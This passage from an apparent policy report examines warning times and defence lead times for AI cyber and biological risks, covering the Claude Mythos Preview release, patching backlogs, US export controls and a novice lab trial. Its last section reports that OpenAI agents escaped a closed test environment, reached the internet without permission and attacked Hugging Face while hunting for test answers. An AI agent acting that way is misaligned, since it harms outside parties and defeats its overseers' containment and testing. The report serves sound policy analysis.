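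California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, but the developers decide what those frameworks contain. According to Anterola and colleagues, no existing authority could enforce a shared minimum standard.

### Defences outside the company

Even clear and binding thresholds would trigger only the developer's own safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' frameworks focus on preventing harm and assume that prevention will work. If it fails, there is no agreed way to alert others. Infrastructure operators and government agencies do not know how developers or other organisations would respond, and they might have to discuss it for the first time during a crisis.

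The present arrangement requires little of anyone but the developer, as Astra shows. OpenAI first warned publicly about the Critical level 27 days before it began to release the model. The imaginary hospital that needs ten days to install a security update could have used that time if it had already chosen such an announcement as its trigger. Replacing old equipment or hiring security staff would take far longer. But OpenAI's framework contains no instruction for hospitals to prepare, and a rating does not identify the flaws that their technicians should fix.

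Mengesha attributes underpreparation more to incentives than to ignorance. The benefits of preparation are spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for spare capacity. Uncertain thresholds make this worse. He cites climate experiments in which players could contribute to prevent a shared disaster. When they did not know exactly where the threshold for disaster lay, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. If AI is similar, a developer's announcement that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed a capability threshold may be enough to trigger its own safeguards but too vague to persuade others to pay for theirs.

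His remedy is a public registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory. Developers, cloud computing companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file the threshold at which each would act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It could reward good plans with access to public computing resources, or require a deposit that an organisation would lose if it failed to act when its threshold was crossed.

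Nobody has built such a registry, and Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out. He recommends regular exercises, which could expose some of these plans. A smaller version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and exercises, so one country or industry could try it without waiting for an international agreement. The filings he describes do not include lead times. If they did, the authority could see which organisations would still be preparing when a dangerous model came out.

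## Claude Mythos and the time defenders had to patch

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. It instead gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. This is a rare case in which a dangerous capability in an AI model led directly to a tailored defence. Anthropic also publishes how many flaws it has reported and how many of them have been patched, so readers can roughly check whether defenders had enough time.

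### A restricted release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security company Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access to Claude Mythos. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks, so their head start began before the announcement. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to use it and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it.

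Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

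Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon. It hoped eventually to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public, but first wanted safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

### What the tests measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. The main one was to capture the simulated corporate network, which takes 32 steps and which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

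AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which captured the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the ability of the model Anthropic had given its partners. Such tests are a reliable signpost only if the tested version is the one in use.

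The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones because no defenders are watching, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also tracks how fast models are improving at smaller hacking tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then works out the longest task that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from one hour, the length would grow in a year to almost three hours at the slower rate and almost six at the faster one.

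AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. It can no longer find out from its tests, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

Some experts doubt that Mythos Preview was such a large advance. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the launch a fantastic publicity move and rejects the claim that the model finds flaws better than others do. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw in an attack. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, on an index of about 15 tests,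 most about exploits.

The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Partners reported many more flaws after April, but they were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Schneier may therefore be right about finding flaws, while Anthropic is right that attackers would gain a great deal from the model, because many of them could probably find flaws already but could not turn them into working attacks.

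### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer, during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. If the trigger is a capability first appearing in a leading model, the buffer is a good estimate of the warning time for anyone whose present defences could not withstand that capability.

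Toner, who writes on AI policy, was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks this would fail because reproducing an AI ability gets cheaper over time, a reason Bernardi and colleagues also gave. A task that needs one of the world's best computing clusters today may run on an expensive gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

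She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide access to a capability, for example by keeping a new model private, which leaves months or years before anyone publishes an open equivalent. Researchers can also forecast a capability earlier, so that preparation starts before any model has it. The restricted release of Mythos Preview was an attempt at delay. Forecasting worked less well, since anyone relying on the trend in Epoch AI's index would have expected exploits of this quality in about November 2026.

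Toner does not claim that the buffer will always be long enough. Power companies and hospitals may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security in time. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. AISI's results show a mild version of this problem. Mythos Preview kept improving as AISI let it process more text, up to the limit of the test, so an attacker may be able to make an old model more capable just by paying for more computing.

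She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, and she does not extend her argument to AI systems that act against people on their own. Even so, she would rather make full use of short buffers than restrict access.

### How long the buffer might last

A developer loses control of a capability once it appears in an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index and by roughly four to seven months on AISI's cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026, defenders' buffer would have ended between early August and early November.

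It is uncertain whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview since then. The most convincing evidence would be a similar result on AISI's two simulations. A high score on a general index would not be enough, because a model can be good at mathematics or programming without being able to take over a network.

The buffer may be longer than the usual lag suggests. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, typical leading models would not match it until about November 2026. Open-weight models that trailed those models by four to seven months would match it between March and June 2027. These dates assume that the old trend has continued, which AISI's results give reason to doubt.

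The buffer could also end before any open-weight model catches up. GPT-5.5 captured AISI's 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview and one more than in the results Anterola and colleagues collected. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards. If criminals could reliably get around those safeguards, they would already have some of the capability Anthropic was withholding.

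Even on the more optimistic dates, defenders would have to keep patching after the buffer ended. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that leading models can complete become 1.8 times as long in four months and 2.8 times as long in seven. By the time an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, companies will probably be patching against a stronger model.

### How much defenders patched

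Organisations that control their own code could move quickly. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its partners' results favourably, but Epoch AI also found an increase in publicly recorded flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious ones was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

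Anthropic published its update 45 days after the announcement, so Mozilla fixed those flaws well within even a four-month buffer.

Open-source projects have been much slower. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still within the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before it becomes public, some had patched flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

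Across flaws of every severity, Openwall (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports on 22 May, and Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 629 patches for 5,087 reports on 2 November. The share of reports patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number left unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were patching around three flaws a day while Anthropic was reporting about 21. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws in November, and every remaining report needed a patch, maintainers would have needed nearly four more years at that rate.

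Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of these will be mistaken and need no patch. But even if every patch had been for one of the 1,862 reports that outside security firms had checked, about two-thirds of those would still be unpatched. By November, the 90-day custom could explain only the delays on reports made since early August.

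The dashboard also covers flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed duplicates from its November totals, so the growth in reports since May is approximate.

Garrity (2026) checked the figures about five months into the project, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3 percent, so the backlog may be less dangerous than Anthropic's severity figures suggest. But if the ledger's count is right, maintainers had fixed even fewer flaws by the end of a four-month buffer.

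Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet, so planners should not use it as a lead time. A more cautious estimate might be 130 days: 30 for a security firm to check the flaw, 90 for the maintainer to write a patch and 10 for the imaginary hospital to install it. That is about a week longer than a four-month buffer. A seven-month buffer would leave more than 80 days to spare, but only for flaws that the firms checked promptly. By November Anthropic's models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, and the firms had reviewed 6,376.

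Anthropic's money went mainly towards using the model. Its $100 million in usage credits was 25 times its donations to open-source security, although partners can use the credits to write patches as well as to find flaws. Once the model had made flaws easy to find, there were too few people to check and repair them. More funding for maintainers before April would have shortened the lead time, and their work would have been useful whichever model came first.

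### The US order and the export controls

The US government had not decided how to respond to a model like Mythos Preview. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump disliked parts of the text and had reportedly heard objections from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

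Trump signed a narrower version of the order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting burdensome regulation that would stifle innovation. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that developers can choose to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release.

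The May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the signed order, the government's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Competitors keep working during that time. A full 30-day review could therefore use up about a quarter of a four-month buffer before software companies started looking for flaws, and a 90-day review would have taken about three-quarters.

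The order also required three agencies to develop a secret test of cyber ability within 60 days, by the beginning of August, and to set the threshold at which it would apply to a model (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*).

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. A related new model, Fable 5, had safeguards against some hacking tasks. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. To be sure of complying, it switched off both models for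 all customers, Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

According to Fortune (2026), on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give "certain trusted partners" access to Mythos 5 but kept its restrictions on Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary's notice, which cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

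The restrictions lasted 18 days. For the first two weeks, nobody could use Anthropic's two newest models, but its other models stayed available, so defenders still had some AI help in finding flaws.

### What people had agreed beforehand

| Response | In place before April 2026? |
|---|---|
| AISI's tests of hacking ability | Yes, AISI had tracked it since 2023 |
| About 90 days to fix a flaw before publication | Yes, an industry custom |
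| US government testing before release | Yes, under voluntary agreements with major developers |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, with early access for defenders | No, Anthropic decided on it for this model |
| Government review for up to 30 days | No, the June order introduced it |
| Export controls on a model already in use | No, the government applied existing powers in a new way |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the existing US testing agreements, which cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

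Before April, the arrangements in place were mostly ways of measuring models and reporting flaws. Nobody had agreed that a particular test result would trigger a particular defence. Anthropic cited no rule requiring the restricted release, and OpenAI's cyber levels applied only to its own models.

Improvisation worked fairly well for the release itself, because Anthropic knew what its model could do, controlled access to it and could recruit partners before the announcement. It worked less well for the government, which had to act before its own agencies had set a threshold. People in Austin could look up when an alert stage would end, but Anthropic had no published value for when the June restrictions would be lifted.

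### Whether governments should plan to intervene

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that Mythos was an easy case and that the government still came close to overreacting. They think defenders may have needed only a few weeks. That fits Mozilla, but the open-source backlog suggests they are too optimistic about everyone else. The backlog also strengthens their main point, that future threats will leave less room to improvise. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build than patches, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

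Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that an unprepared government will have to either crack down or accept whatever a new model brings. If civilian agencies can't assess a dangerous open-weight model, intelligence agencies could easily persuade political leaders to ban it, perhaps on secret evidence. During the Mythos episode, one senior White House official proposed requiring developers to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must do with new drugs. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open-weight models now, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards. They would begin with voluntary reviews and expect legislation later.

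Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of government restrictions. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before the June order, they call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures, but the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want. The June export controls seem to have had all three.

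They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. A government might start by reviewing a few releases, then require licences for open-weight models, and eventually control what researchers may publish. They point out that the US government tried to restrict encryption software, which now protects online banking and shopping, and later gave up.

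They would rather spend on resilience, which in this report's terms means mostly generic defences. They suggest paying people to report flaws in more kinds of software, and using AI to test the security of schools, hospitals and power grids. They note that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Those tools were freely available, and defenders came to rely on them. But they admit that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences caught up, and that the US government is bad at the patient, shared work that resilience requires.

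The two essays disagree less than their tone suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan see voluntary testing before release as a fairly modest step that could give defenders time, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins also want stronger defences in society. The patching figures support both positions. Delay helped organisations that could use the time to patch, but it did much less for volunteer maintainers who already had too many reports to handle. Kapoor and Narayanan do not estimate how long their preferred defences would take to build. If they take years, a delay of a few months is too short to build them from nothing, and governments would have to begin before the next warning.

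Leicht and Phillips-Robins raise another problem for any plan triggered by a developer's announcement. In April Anthropic chose to tell the public and US officials what Mythos Preview could do, and two months later the government shut down Anthropic's newest models with little explanation. The next company to find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may hesitate to report it. Defenders would then lose part of the buffer because they would not know it had begun.

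## AI-assisted biological weapons and defences that take years

When Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's engineers could start fixing them straight away. Defences against a new disease take much longer because they depend on laboratories, equipment and factories that have to be funded long before the outbreak. The evidence on how much AI would help an attacker is also hard to interpret.

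### Four defences and their lead times

Biosecurity proposals usually include four measures. Firms that make DNA to order can screen each order by checking the customer's identity and looking for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Laboratories can watch for unusual infections. Governments can stockpile masks and other protective equipment and pay for vaccines.

| Measure | Type | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
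| Screening of DNA orders | Generic across pathogens, but only against misuse of synthetic DNA | 29 months for the latest US rules |
| Pathogen surveillance | Generic | Long, but no figure |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Generic | Long, but no figure |
| Vaccine against a new pathogen | Tailored | 11 months to the first public doses for Covid-19 |

Screening has the best-documented timetable. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus chemically, which showed that the technology could be misused. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps. Private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that did not vet the order properly, according to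 the policy brief *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Screening still stayed largely voluntary for decades.

In April 2024 the Biden administration required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids from firms that screen orders. An executive order of 5 May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government page. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and will take full effect in October 2027. The government took 18 months to write the policy and will need another 11 to phase it in.

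The new rules are stricter than the old ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, will test the screening software instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money.

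Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a law, hopes Congress will pass one early in 2027 and give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, binding rules for all providers would arrive in early 2028, and any phase-in period would delay their full effect.

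Uncertain funding could cause further delay. Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*.

Covid-19 is a rough guide to how long a vaccine takes. Britain began vaccinating the public in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, but did not reach most of the population until well into 2021. A vaccine against a pathogen that researchers understood less well could take much longer.

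The other two measures have no such record. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles have long lead times, but they do not say how long, so a planner cannot tell whether a warning of 12 months would be enough. A government would need estimates from its own health agencies before it could set a trigger for either measure.

Only the vaccine is clearly tailored, and a government can't learn from an AI test which vaccine to make, because a model that helps novices with laboratory work might help them with many pathogens. The signal for starting on a particular vaccine is the first sample from a patient, or good intelligence about a plot. An AI signpost can only prompt more preparatory work: surveillance to find that sample sooner, masks for people to wear until the vaccine is ready, and factories to produce it faster. Toner includes drugs and vaccines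 that work against whole groups of viruses, which would reduce the need to guess which virus to prepare for.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

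The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). This difference is far too small to show that either group did better.

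The AI group did somewhat better on single tasks. In growing human cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The gap fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

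Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 28 percent could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

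The main result is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group had a lower opinion of its models in the eighth week than in the second. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

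One explanation is that laboratory work relies on practical skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Another is that the models were often wrong. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Developers can probably fix bad advice with a better model, but a lack of manual skill may hold novices back for longer.

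### What the developers concluded

Developers have two main kinds of biological threshold. The lower concerns help for people with little expertise, and the higher concerns help for experts or the creation of new and worse threats. Anterola and colleagues collected developers' judgements up to April 2026.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Treated as reached since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Not reached by Mythos Preview or Claude Opus 4.7 |
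| OpenAI | Treated as reached by GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-5.5 | Tests of GPT-5.5 meant to rule it out |
| Google DeepMind | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | None published |

Participants in the trial, who were novices in Massachusetts, could use Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 after its release in August. So Anthropic and OpenAI were treating models as potentially dangerous in novices' hands while the trial's participants were gaining rather little from them.

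The companies had reasons for concern. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Anthropic ran trials in which people wrote laboratory plans with or without AI. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold gain Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the apparent rise and fall could be due to chance.

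### Why the signals diverge

Anthropic's trials scored written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work. The distinction matters because an attacker would have to succeed at every stage of a long process. Anterola and colleagues write this as a product:

chance of success = chance at stage 1 × chance at stage 2 × …

where each chance assumes that the attacker got through the earlier stages. Imagine a process with only two stages. The attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding the right information and then a 2 percent chance of doing the practical work, so the overall chance is 1 percent. An AI adviser that made the first stage certain would raise the total only to 2 percent. A model can therefore score very well on biology questions without making an attack much more likely.

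This is reassuring only while the practical stages stay difficult. Laboratory robots, AI protein-design tools, and AI agents that run other scientific software could all make them easier. Anterola and colleagues also warn that an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage, in which case treating it as a single obstacle understates the risk.

The burden of proof also differs. Hong and colleagues asked whether they could show that AI helps, while Anthropic asked whether it could rule out that AI helps too much. When evidence is thin, the answer to both questions can be no. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is compatible with AI slightly reducing a novice's chances or more than doubling them. The trial and the precautionary classifications therefore do not really contradict each other, although each leaves a very different impression when read alone.

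The companies' wording adds to the confusion. Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold. It also admitted that, on a literal reading, many models already give the "significant help" described in the higher one. It said this reading did not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably rewrite the text. A health ministry that had tied its spending to the higher threshold would have to decide whether to follow the literal wording or Anthropic's interpretation.

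Anterola and colleagues tried to define a common biological trigger, as they had for cyberattacks, and concluded that nobody can do so yet. They found no test that covers the whole process, that outside experts accept and that models have not already mastered. There is also no record of past attacks to check estimates against, because sophisticated biological attacks are rare. They suggest that safeguards might start when experts estimate that AI has doubled an attacker's chance of success, with the gain concentrated in the practical stages. But nobody has collected those estimates in a form that companies could share.

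### Old models and slow trials

The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the last session and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it. Both models were 15 months old when NTI described the new screening rules in November 2026. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems make fewer mistakes in some of the tasks their participants failed, and that people are likely to get better at using AI. They warn against reading their result as a worst case.

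A trial like this is also a slow signpost, because nearly eight months passed between the first session and publication. If a model that greatly helped novices came out today and researchers began a similar trial immediately, governments would learn the result about eight months later. They would then have to begin work on defences that take years.

In some respects, though, the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require anyone to complete the whole process. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider obtaining equipment and regulated materials a serious obstacle in itself. A larger gain with newer models would therefore not necessarily mean an equally large increase in danger.

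A new trial with 2026 models would be more useful than further argument about the old one. It would need more participants or easier tasks than the old trial, in which a success rate near 5 percent left too few successes to compare.

### Whether the trigger is already behind us

Toner argued in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens, though she did not claim that models could do this yet. She counts the buffer from when people can clearly see that a capability is coming, and she cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

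To check her argument against the dates, suppose the warning came in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so by May 2026 people could probably download a model roughly as capable and remove its safeguards. The executive order on DNA screening also dates from May 2025, although no AI threshold prompted it, and its rules will not take full effect until October 2027. On these dates the warning time was at most 12 months and the lead time was 29, which leaves a gap of at least 17 months even for researchers with federal funding.

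The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that existing defences will fail once anyone can download a model like Claude Opus 4. If the trial's estimate is about right, they will fail only with some later model, and nobody knows when that will come. But the trial is evidence about what models could do in 2025, while Toner's claim is about what future models will do. Only a forecast could work as the trigger for a measure that takes 29 months, just as the Environment Agency has to act on projected tides.

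Toner's evidence for the forecast is thin because it comes largely from a developer's description of its own product. She also says she is not a biosecurity expert and that her list of measures is only a sketch. A reader could reasonably accept her timing and leave the choice of measures to others.

### Starting without a trigger

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that the United States will not be able to build resilience to biological weapons after developers have made AI models that speed up the weapons' creation. Their argument does not depend on whether a threshold has been crossed. They therefore want governments to set up DNA screening and pathogen surveillance ahead of time, and to stockpile protective equipment. Reviewing models before release would help, but it would not make these defences quicker to put in place.

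This is the same reasoning as Dewar and colleagues' test, under which planners should consider acting now if the warning time is likely to be shorter than the time the work takes. It does not depend on any company's tests, but it sets no limit on spending. If an ambiguous threat and a slow defence are enough to justify spending, they justify spending on a great many things, and the argument does not establish how much masks, laboratories and factories are each worth.

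Critics can object that the money may go to a threat that never materialises. Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that influential people, including the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, dismiss most such concerns as hypothetical. Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were more real, but a sceptic can say that biology has produced nothing comparable. There is no known AI-assisted attack, and the largest trial found no clear benefit. Health budgets are limited, and money spent on a hypothetical pathogen can't be spent on diseases that are killing people now. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in AI policy generally, where acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed.

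This reply is weakest against surveillance and protective equipment, because natural outbreaks are certain to continue. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whose views 王 also reports, wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital readiness for future pandemics, whether natural or man-made. A government persuaded by her would buy much of what Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend even if it thought the AI threat was imaginary, though it would buy less of it or buy it later.

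Screening is a harder case because it does nothing against a natural pandemic. If nobody ever tries to misuse synthetic DNA, the suppliers' costs and the extra work for university safety officers will have been wasted. But the concern is older than today's AI models. Nobody used a chatbot to make the smallpox purchase in 2006, and an expert might misuse synthetic DNA without any help from AI. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening while the trial evidence was still ambiguous.

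Planners can decide how far to go using the strength-of-evidence scale that Haasnoot and colleagues apply to sea level. In the pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues put the probability that AI helps at all with a typical task at about 86 percent. The remaining 14 percent is not a p-value, but if it is treated as roughly equivalent to one, the signal counts as moderate. A moderate signal would justify research and preparation but not normally the largest investments. There is an exception for slow defences against disasters, which plainly covers a severe pandemic. But the signal is only evidence that AI helps a little with harmless tasks, not that it makes a catastrophe likely.

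The sceptics' reply is most convincing against stockpiling vaccines for particular pathogens. Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic but faced a coronavirus, and an attacker who knew which vaccines a country held could choose a different pathogen.

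## Unauthorised actions by AI agents and government crisis triggers

In July 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. OpenAI had given the agents a hard hacking test inside a closed environment. Without being asked to, they escaped from that environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for the test answers.

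With Mythos Preview and the biology tests, the worry was what malicious people might do with a model, but no malicious person was involved this time. OpenAI's own staff needed a warning first, then Hugging Face, then anyone else whose systems the agents could reach. Both companies have published dates, so readers can check how long the warning took.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The information about the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

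| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | about 45 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | 6 before |
| 11 July | The agents got into Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
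| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and staff began stopping the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | 10 after |
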